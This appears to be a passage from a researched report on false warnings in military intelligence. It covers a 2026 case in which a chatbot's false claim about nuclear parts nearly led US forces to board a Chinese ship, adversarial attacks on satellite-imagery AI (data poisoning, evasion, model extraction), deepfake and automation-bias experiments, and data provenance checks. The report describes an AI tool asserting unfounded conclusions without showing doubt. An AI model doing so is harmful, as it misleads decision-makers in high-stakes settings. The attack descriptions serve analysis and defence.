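The officials also had more time to go back to the evidence than they would have had after a missile warning, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes time to organise. But the evidence was harder to check. Warning staff can check whether a radar has detected a missile, but neither radar nor a satellite photograph can identify machine parts inside a ship. Searching the ship would have settled the question, but sending armed troops aboard might itself have started a confrontation.

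### How close it came to a conflict

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Sam Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction and deserved far more attention than speculation about rogue AI. By contrast, The Maritime Executive describes the cancelled operation as merely a misuse of resources, though it says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

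A similar accusation in 1993 did not lead to fighting. The United States said it had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and China protested angrily. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because China had agreed to the search. An armed boarding during a war would have given the crew, and any Chinese warship nearby, much less time to understand what was happening. The case also shows that intelligence agencies can make almost the same mistake without AI.

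The 2026 claim met most of the conditions for escalation. It reached officers through a channel they trusted, went uncorrected long enough to influence them, and caused aircraft to take off. The last condition, a forceful response from the other side, was missing. The published accounts contain no report that China noticed the preparations.

### Gaps in the evidence

CNN's sources are anonymous, and neither the intelligence report nor the analyst's exchange with the chatbot is public. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told the network that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. CNN also did not say where the ship was going, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits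 Times.

According to Ynet and Schuler, the Pentagon and the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command did not respond to CNN's questions, but Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says they declined to comment. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the region, did not immediately reply to AFP. The Jerusalem Post's second-hand account, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, credits an analyst with finding the mistake, while CNN's own text credits officials who examined the analyst's report.

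Outsiders don't know what the cargo was, so they cannot tell what kind of error the chatbot made. It may have hallucinated the nuclear parts. Or it may have misread a real item on the manifest, since many pumps, metals and electronic parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. A human analyst could easily make the second mistake, so it would be weaker evidence of a problem specific to AI.

Why the analyst examined this ship also matters, because few ships carry nuclear weapons parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot recognises every such cargo but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 innocent ships. If 1 ship in 100,000 carries nuclear parts, a flagged ship has about a 1 per cent chance of carrying them. If good earlier intelligence had raised the chance to 1 in 100 before the chatbot was used, a flagged ship would have a 91 per cent chance. An officer reading the report therefore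 needed to know why the analyst had suspected the ship before the chatbot answered.

A few days after CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for an investigation. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access. Their letter cites a "public report" of the aborted operation and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not independently confirm what happened.

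The letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in the American strike on Minab, the Iranian city where a school was hit. AI's role in the attack is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. If so, the failure differed from a chatbot drawing a false conclusion about a ship, because the correct information existed but did not reach or influence the people who approved the strike.

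### An error that a deceiver could imitate

The ship case was an AI error because, according to CNN, the chatbot drew a false conclusion from intelligence that nobody is known to have falsified. A fabrication would require an adversary who wanted the United States to believe the claim. No published account alleges that anyone planted the evidence, and it is hard to see how an outsider could have known that this analyst would ask a chatbot about this manifest.

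The case is still relevant to deliberate deception. Once the statement about nuclear parts was in a standard report, readers could not easily tell whether it came from an intercept, a public website or the chatbot itself. A false claim planted by a hostile source would gain the same authority if an analyst's software accepted it and rewrote it in official language.

People have made this kind of mistake too, as the NSA did with its misleading translation after the supposed Gulf of Tonkin attack in 1964. But the NSA's analysts knew they were unsure, whereas a chatbot's answer may show no doubt. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer may only produce more plausible text.

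AI could also spread an error more widely than one analyst would. If five offices ask the same model the same question, they may all get the same wrong answer, and their reports would then seem to confirm one another.

### Attacks on software that reads satellite images

An adversary may also try to manipulate an AI tool directly. The researcher Jingjie He identifies four threats to AI that analyses satellite images.

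| Threat | Definition | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns, so that it later makes mistakes | False warning or concealment |
| Evasion | An attacker alters what a trained model examines, so that it misclassifies what is there | Concealment or, less obviously, false warning |
| Data inference | An attacker uses a model's answers to learn about the data used to train it | Leaked information |
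| Model extraction | An attacker uses a model's answers to build a close copy of it | Leaked information |

Data poisoning and evasion could both produce a false warning, for example by causing software to report missile launchers at an empty site. They could also cause it to miss real launchers, which is probably the more common aim, since states usually want to hide their missiles. Although concealment does not raise a false alarm, it can add to a crisis later, because a government that discovers its software has missed a deployment may stop trusting its reports that other sites are quiet.

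Data inference and model extraction might reveal which places an intelligence agency watches or what its software can recognise. Neither puts false data into a warning system, but this knowledge could help someone plan a later deception, and so may contribute indirectly to a false warning.

Poisoning and evasion can make software misread a genuine satellite image, and a detector for AI-made images would not catch the error. A person who looks at the original image may see at once that the supposed launcher is a lorry. But analysts can't make that check if they see only a written summary, and they may never make it if the software processes too many images for people to look at most of them.

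Timing is also difficult for an attacker, who has to corrupt the training data before the developers train the model, perhaps long before a crisis, and may not know how the finished system will behave or whether its users will notice the corruption. Evasion can happen closer to the event but depends on which model the target uses. None of the recent incidents described so far is known to have involved either attack. Conventional weaknesses in military networks may be the more immediate concern. Raw Story cites an Army cyber general's warning that AI has caused a "tenfold" increase in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks.

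### AI tools across the US military

OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a 2024 trial by the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force of about 2,500 that spent much of the year at sea in the Pacific. The Marines who sorted foreign intelligence and alerted their superiors to local threats used generative AI for that work for the first time.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. The strategy covers uses from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and includes a project to turn intelligence into military capabilities more quickly. The department's three million civilian and military personnel would get leading AI models at every classification level, according to a memo announcing the strategy, The Jerusalem Post reported. Hegseth also promised to "unleash experimentation"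 and remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China in a technology that speeds up battlefield decisions.

The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. These principles do not specify which documents an analyst should reread before sending a report. CNN's sources described a decentralised effort in which organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. According to The Maritime Executive, they also said that comparable errors had happened before. It is therefore hard to know whether the ship case was exceptional or just the one that became public.

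An office that has learned where one AI model tends to fail may have to learn again when the model is replaced, which can happen quickly. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the AI company Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

A shared standard would not reduce the number of reports that reviewers have to check. If AI lets analysts write five times as many reports and the share of false ones stays the same, there will be five times as many false reports, and the same number of reviewers will have a fifth of the time to check each report. Specialists may also be scarce. According to The Decoder, Shanahan, the retired general who has written about AI in nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two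 decades and that he could already barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Users may not make good use of the time they have. Nicholas Clark (2025), a former intelligence officer with special operations units, had written about the problem in *The Dangers of Overreliance* before the ship incident. Defense One (2026) reported in March that researchers at the Wharton business school had found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

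Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops must be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, 1 June 2026). In August he said that faster AI-supported intelligence had enabled missions that special forces could not have carried out years ago, but that hostile users of simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). Neither report connects his remarks with the Chinese ship.

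Missile warning has stronger checks than the ship report seems to have had, but AI may still influence what officers believe about a rival's intentions before an alarm sounds. Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems may create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand events. For example, a false report that a rival was supplying nuclear parts could make a later, unrelated radar alarm seem more believable.

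Other countries and groups face similar risks when they use AI to analyse American forces. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was applying its Claude models to public information to identify and track US naval positions. An automated system that accepted false ship-tracking data, like the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021, could report that a warship was approaching when it was still in port. A commander without good satellites might have little else to check the report against.

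## Experiments and war games with decision-makers

In an experiment, researchers can give the same false information to many people, change one detail at a time and count the responses. They cannot rerun the 2026 operation against the Chinese ship to see whether other officers would have believed the same false report. But participants in experiments know they are in an exercise, and most have never worked in a command post.

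### A fabricated video in a NATO trial

The most alarming result comes from a NATO experiment, but it is also the worst documented. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, supplied fake material for the experiment in late 2025. Rauschenbach, who runs the company's public sector business, describes it in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*. Experienced military planners worked through a crisis in a fictional region. They had detailed, verified reports that no threat was imminent, but also received deepfakes and the output of hostile AI analysis tools. Under time pressure, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action.

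If the account is right, a fake reached trained officers, survived comparison with better evidence and led to an order. But the company does not say how many planners took part, how many favoured action, or what a similar group did without the video. Planners in an exercise usually expect to plan something, so some might have ordered action anyway. The hostile analysis tools may also have influenced them. Testing a group that read the same false claim as plain text would also have helped show how much the deepfake added.

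Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection, a product the company sells. The trial only weakly supports this conclusion, because people who disregarded verified intelligence might also disregard a detector's alert. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no independent evidence.

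NATO has published much less. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes a September event in Portugal that included an experiment called "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence". Three companies, from France, Britain and the United States, took part with eight supporting experts. This was probably the same trial, but NATO mentions neither Reality Defender nor deepfakes and gives no result. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) and NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) both describe the programme's closing event in Istanbul, and neither mentions a deepfake trial. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), which reviews the programme's results, does not mention one either, though it lists cognitive warfare among the topics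 for 2026. NATO might not want to publicise that its planners were fooled, so its silence does not disprove the company's story, but the story still has only one source, and that source has an interest in it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual reality simulation, puts one person in the position of an American president. Early warning systems report that nuclear missiles are approaching, and the player has 15 minutes to respond. The retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World* by IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute that helped develop the simulation. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt ran it with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in late 2021, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security reports. They concluded that their results "call into question" whether any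 president would decide rationally under an incoming strike. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025) gives other researchers access to the transcripts, which include interviews with the players afterwards. Their conclusion is about how people choose a response, and provides little evidence of how well they can recognise a false warning.

How advisers present the choices may matter as much as the warning. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, from Arithmetic of Compassion, a website on the psychology of mass suffering, summarises experiments in which many people chose not to launch when the options included "no launch". When the options left it out, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they felt deeply uneasy. A false warning would therefore be more dangerous if the briefing that followed offered only strike options.

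The largest of these studies, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), is a war game about cyber attacks on nuclear command systems. Its 580 players, more than half of them senior professionals, played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in two crises. In the first, a neighbour of equal strength seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

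The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and told some teams that the enemy had the same weapon against them. A team could have the weapon, the vulnerability, both, or neither. Many scholars would have expected the vulnerable teams to strike first, for fear of losing control of their own missiles.

The results showed the opposite. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 21 per cent of teams with only the weapon and 11 per cent of teams with both the weapon and the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, but no team without the weapon did. Confidence in the weapon also encouraged other attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. About 30 per cent of teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. Among players on teams with only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per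 cent in the second said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

Players who distrusted their own systems mostly became more cautious, which is mildly reassuring about the effects of doubtful data. But some teams responded to the vulnerability by automating the launch decision or delegating it to lower commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under such an order, a false report that hackers had disabled the network could start a nuclear war.

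The players received no fabricated sensor data, so the game did not test false warnings directly. The teams also had no live opponent to react to their moves. With 115 teams in four groups, 21 per cent of a group is only about six teams, and the cyber weapon was deliberately more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes a later series of games that is more relevant because it varied the structure of the early warning network.

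### Advice from a machine

The automation bias that Johnson warns about has an opposite called algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which might be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

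Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to have made people more willing to defer to AI. Participants also followed an adviser more often if they had read that it had been extensively tested and trained.

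Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice rounds with no time limit, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice, while a trained radar operator would have much more.

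In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison focuses on the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing.

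Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the study cannot establish it. The cadets knew more about AI, took the test three years later, and scored 77 per cent during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, but the cadets may also differ in unmeasured ways. They are also students in their early twenties with no experience of directing a real air defence.

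Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. That figure may be too high. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they count 1,592 of these for the public and 516 for the cadets. But the design should have produced about 1,560 and 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, whether or not the AI agreed. The counts therefore seem to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, and who had no reason to change it.

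### Spotting fakes and doubting the truth

Members of the public are often poor at recognising generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people were right 54 per cent of the time on a deliberately difficult set, taking about seven seconds per picture. In *MiRAGeNews* (2024), participants judged news pictures together with their captions and recognised 97 per cent of the real items but only 46 per cent of the generated ones, so their main mistake was taking generated items for real. A review in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance and tended to think that AI-generated images, audio and text were human-made.

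Warnings about deepfakes can push people towards the opposite mistake, disbelieving real videos. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 participants watched an actor playing a politician call for a law that would make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some saw the real recording and others a deepfake of it. Half of each group saw a warning above the video that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

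The warning made people more suspicious of both versions, but no better at telling them apart. In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights, an unusual position for his party. The share who thought the clip was a deepfake was 24 per cent without a warning and 35 per cent with one. The warning also reduced the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points. A politician seeking the liar's dividend could therefore benefit just by reminding people that deepfakes exist.

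The participants were online volunteers, and they read the warning immediately before the video. The effect may fade within days, or grow if people hear such warnings constantly. Deepfakes were also much rarer in 2020 than they are now.

More detailed training may avoid the problem. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report a 2024 test of 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images of people, took a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of generated images, and then judged 40 more. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before the lesson and rose by 9 percentage points after it. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. In an earlier experiment that Kamali and colleagues cite, training helped people spot fake faces but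 made them 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

With so few analysts, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and for real images it could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 point to nearly 28. Every analyst received the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice at the task. Even after training, they were wrong about nearly one image in five. The images also showed people, whose hands and teeth can reveal a fake, while a satellite picture of a missile base has no such clues.

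### Two opposite mistakes

The participants in these studies made both mistakes, and how often they made each depended on what the researchers had led them to expect.

| Study and condition | False material accepted | True material rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *MiRAGeNews* | 54% of generated news items | 3% of real items |
| Ternovski and colleagues, no warning | 44% thought the deepfake was real | 24% thought the Romney clip was fake |
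| Ternovski and colleagues, with warning | 26% thought the deepfake was real | 35% thought the Romney clip was fake |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | 18% of rounds with wrong AI advice | Unclear |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 8% of rounds with wrong AI advice | Unclear |

The studies used different tasks, so only the direction of the errors can be compared, not the percentages. People with no particular reason for suspicion tended to accept fakes. People given a general warning accepted fewer fakes but rejected more genuine material. A government that responded to AI fakes mainly by telling its officials to be suspicious would probably get the same result.

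Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. The analysts scored 72 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the public in Pavão's test, but the public saw harder images and spent only a few seconds on each, while the analysts had unlimited time. Kamali and colleagues also cite research in which professional experience with forensics or face recognition did not reliably improve performance. In the war game, nuclear and cyber experts used the cyber weapon, as did students. The NATO planners were also experienced, but in planning campaigns, which may not have included checking videos.

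People may also act on an image without being convinced it is real. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when an AI-made image showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, after a minor earthquake. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. That was a sensible precaution even if managers doubted the image, because a delay does far less harm than a derailment. American officers reasoned the same way when they had bomber crews start their engines in June 1980. Experiments that test only whether people think an image is real would miss this kind of decision.

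### What an exercise leaves out

It is hard to predict how real danger would change the participants' behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn mention research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, which is the opposite of what Johnson expects. Past accidents have involved both too much trust in automation and too little. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The units involved normally favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the warship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

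Games can be more absorbing than surveys. Schneider and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that players came to treat a game as "either real or as one that could be real". But players usually have only the information in the briefing pack. Most of the experiments with images and videos, like the laboratory tests of satellite images, gave participants no other sources to check, so they probably overstate how often a well-equipped headquarters would believe a fake. The missing details of the NATO trial matter so much because it is the exception, in which planners reportedly had good intelligence and ignored it.

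Most participants in the image and aircraft tests also worked alone, whereas a staff can correct one person's mistake. In the war game, a team removed its head of government for pressing to use nuclear weapons.

The mix of real and fake material is also artificial. Half the images Kamali and colleagues chose were fake, and the analysts knew they were looking for fakes. In ordinary work nearly everything may be genuine, so an analyst has less reason to look closely. Armed forces could run more realistic tests with classified sources, but they would have good reason to keep the results secret.

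## Ways to check that sensor data is genuine

Outside an experiment, warning officers, analysts and journalists can usually compare a report with other sources, and can also look for technical evidence of where the data came from. Whether a check helps depends on the kind of false data and the time available, which may be a few minutes for a missile launch or several days for a troop build-up.

### Digital signatures

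A digital signature lets a recipient detect any change made to data after it was signed. The signing equipment runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of numbers. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different string. The equipment then uses a secret number, its private key, to turn the string into a signature, which it sends with the data. The recipient computes the string again from the data received and uses a matching public key to check that the signature fits it. Anyone may hold the public key, because it can check signatures but not make them. A computer can sign or check data in well under a second, which is fast enough even for a missile warning.

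Signatures work best against tampering, but they can't protect data before it is signed. In *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, Crosby and Brenning, engineers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, trace an image's path from the lens through the satellite's computer, a radio link, a ground station and a distributor to the user. Ground systems are generally easier for intruders to reach than the satellite. The two engineers therefore propose separate hardware that signs each image almost as soon as the sensor has turned light into numbers. They compare it to a notary who watches someone take a photograph and then certifies it.

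An experiment in Stratosphere IPS's *Security of an In-orbit Satellite* shows why the signing hardware should be separate. At first, ordinary software on the satellite signed the data. It ran on the same machine as the researchers' malware, so a sophisticated attack could have defeated it. The researchers then connected a signing chip directly to the camera.

Crosby and Brenning list six things that a user must be able to trust: the time of the image, the location, the direction of the camera, the camera's identity, the content of the file and the view in front of the lens. A signature covers the camera's identity and the file's content, as long as nobody has stolen the private key. It can also cover time, location and direction if the signing hardware has its own clock and position sensors. It cannot show that the view was real. They write that feeding a fabricated scene to the sensor "can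 circumvent all other security controls". Similarly, a radar that received a spoofed echo would produce false data with a valid signature.

Past false alarms illustrate the difference. Signed data from the Soviet satellite would have passed the check in 1983, because the satellite's sensors really had received bright infrared light. If NORAD's displays had accepted only data signed by a satellite or radar in 1979, they probably would not have shown the simulated attack. In 1980, the check would have caught the faulty chip's error if messages had been signed before they reached the chip, but not if they had been signed afterwards.

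A check can also fail because of a damaged transmission or an out-of-date key, even if no one has altered the data. An attacker who could not forge a warning might still corrupt genuine data so that officers rejected it. After a failed check, staff would need another way to find out what the sensor had detected.

Ordinary processing also causes signature checks to fail. Most people can't use raw satellite images until someone corrects the distortions in them. A correction might multiply a pixel's value by 10 and add 5, which turns a 1 into a 15. The file then no longer matches its signature, although nobody has tampered with it. *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations* (2022) offers a partial solution, in which the user reverses the arithmetic and checks the recovered original. This works only for steps that lose no information, which rules out stretching an image to fit a map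 and compression that discards detail. Users of finished images therefore still have to trust the company that processed them.

### Signed data from test-ban stations and navigation satellites

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban already puts a digital signature on each station's data, and devices on the equipment cases detect tampering. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs the network, whose members include governments that deeply distrust one another. The stations measure shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. When complete, the network will have 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 per cent of them are running, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

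Local institutions operate the stations, so a government that wanted to hide a test might be able to get to the equipment that would record it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper from the network's early days, recommended public keys for this kind of shared monitoring because they let each member check signatures without being able to make them, whereas any member given a shared secret key could use it to forge data. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that many stations' coverage overlaps, which makes it harder to hide an explosion by tampering with one station.

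A missile warning network could use the same technique, but with fewer benefits. The test-ban network sends its data to member states, which usually have days to study an event. States keep their missile warning data secret, so a rival cannot check it even if it is signed. The test-ban network could still help refute a fabricated report of a nuclear explosion, because shock waves from a real one would travel through the ground to distant stations within minutes, although radioactive particles can take days.

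A growing number of navigation users experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it, according to the European Commission (2025). Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, adds a signature to its navigation data to guard against spoofing. This free service formally began in July 2025, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs it. A suitable receiver can check the signature and reject data that did not come from Galileo.

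This protection is incomplete because a receiver works out its position from both the data in each satellite's message and the time the signal takes to arrive, and the signature covers only the data. EUSPA plans a further service to protect the timing measurement. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also describes authentication of the American GPS system's navigation data as a future step. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems supplement it, so an airliner cannot depend on it alone. OSNMA would not have prevented the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021, because someone apparently added those positions to a public data feed without deceiving any ship's receiver.

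### Provenance records

Images that alarm the public have usually passed from the sensor through editors, picture agencies and social media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed a standard for recording that history. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a camera or program attaches signed statements to a file, covering details such as how it was created. Someone who edits the image can record the changes and sign again. A viewer's software can check in seconds who signed each step and whether anything changed in between.

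The record is only as trustworthy as the people who sign it. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, helps software recognise genuine news publishers, but its *Media Provenance* makes clear that IPTC vouches for a publisher's identity, not for the truth of its content. If a careless picture agency signed and sold a fake image, the image would have a valid record. The suspect images that reached German newsrooms in 2026 could have had valid records in the same way.

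A supplier may also sell an image that has been deliberately altered. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Dutch company once sold it a doctored image of Volkel Air Base. If the company had signed the image after the alteration, the signature would have been valid. The Federation's analyst Matt Korda worries that governments could ask satellite companies or mapping services under their influence to alter images of a new missile silo so that it no longer looks suspicious. Blurring a site, by contrast, attracts attention. In 2018 Korda reported that the Russian mapping service Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which unintentionally revealed their locations.

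Satellite companies have started to sign their products but do not yet seem to have adopted C2PA. The clearest example is Satellogic, an Earth observation company that has signed every package of images it delivers since 8 September 2025. Satellogic's *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables* explains that the company signs a list of hashes, one for each file in the package. The signature shows that the files came from Satellogic's processing system and have not changed since. It does not protect the data between the satellite's sensor and that system, and customers may skip the check. ESA, the European Space Agency, has a broader project to trace every organisation that has handled an image and to rate how far users should trust each one.

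Few images elsewhere have provenance records. In a July 2026 sample, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found them on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent, up from 0.09 per cent in May. Social media platforms also remove the records from some files when processing them, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (2026). As long as nearly all genuine images lack a record, a missing record is almost no evidence of forgery. But if an analyst knew that a company signed everything it released, an unsigned image bearing that company's name would be suspicious.

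### Watermarks in AI output

A watermark marks the fake image instead of the genuine one. Google's watermark, SynthID, is a pattern that people cannot see but Google's software can detect. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable, and that Google used SynthID to comply.

When critics objected to Google Earth's short-lived image generator in July 2026, Google replied that anyone unsure about an image could use its Gemini app or image search to look for SynthID. The company's block on harmful subjects did not stop Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher. He asked for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told Brumfiel that "nothing was refused".

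According to Korda, researchers also quickly disproved Google's assurance about the watermark. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* (2026) cites Van Ess's point that the check helps only if the image reaches the viewer unaltered. Images on social media have often been copied, cropped or compressed several times. Korda also objected that casual viewers would not bother to check. A visible label would reach more of them, though a forger could crop it out.

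Finding a watermark is still useful. The fake aerial picture of a destroyed US base in Kuwait contained Google's watermark, which gave fact-checkers stronger evidence than an AI detector's result, since such detectors often fail on unfamiliar fakes. Finding no watermark shows very little, because some generators don't add one, and a government planning a deception could use one of those. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch pranksters and people chasing views than an intelligence service.

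Even when a detector correctly finds that AI altered an image, the event shown may be real. On 28 February 2026, an X account in the name of the Chinese company MizarVision (possibly an impostor) posted a colour image of a burning ship at Iran's Konarak naval base. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that it closely resembled an image the satellite company Vantor had released the same day, taken by a satellite that records only in black and white. Vantor's Stephen Wood said that someone had used AI to add the colour. A detector could correctly report that AI had altered the picture, but a user would be wrong to conclude that no ship had burned.

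### Comparison with other evidence

Comparing a report with independent evidence can expose every kind of false data, including data that a working sensor recorded from a false signal. Vantor did this with the fake image in news reports of a fire at Niamey airport. Its GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on 29 January 2026, the day of the attack, so staff could compare ground features in the two images. They found that the news image had been altered throughout and, in Wood's words, "was not even the right airport".

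Older images show the layout of the airport's runways and buildings, so the mistake could have been detected without a new photograph. Vantor's same-day image also showed the airport's condition after the attack, which archived images could not. It refuted the claim of a fire at the terminal but did not cast doubt on the attack itself. SpaceNews does not report how long the discovery took, but even several hours would have been quick enough for most decisions about an airport in Niger.

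Analysts can make some checks within minutes and without a satellite of their own. They can look up the orbit of the satellite that supposedly took an image and see whether it was in the right place at the stated time. They can also check whether the shadows match the sun's position at that time and whether weather records show thick cloud over the site. These checks catch careless forgeries and old pictures with new captions, but they are weaker against altered genuine images, which keep the correct shadows. The *Tehran Times* fake was an altered genuine image, and comparison with an older image of the same base exposed it because the cars were parked in the same places in both.

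A different kind of sensor can catch deceptions that a second photograph would miss. Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. An optical satellite would record these decoys accurately, and a signature would confirm only that nobody had altered the image, but radar might reveal that a painted bomber is flat. Pictures of decoys can also be fake. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes a viral picture of painted aircraft that was made with AI.

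The wait for a new image depends on where the satellites are. Vantor (2026) advertises up to 15 visits a day with its ten satellites, or one every 96 minutes on average. In March 2023, two of its optical satellites and two radar satellites from another company, Umbra, imaged the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas within 82 minutes. Delivery adds time, although EUSI (2024), a European seller of satellite images, advertises it within 15 minutes of collection. These are the companies' best figures, and cloud or competing orders could lengthen the wait. An analyst with good access could probably check a reported troop movement within hours, which is too slow for a missile warning.

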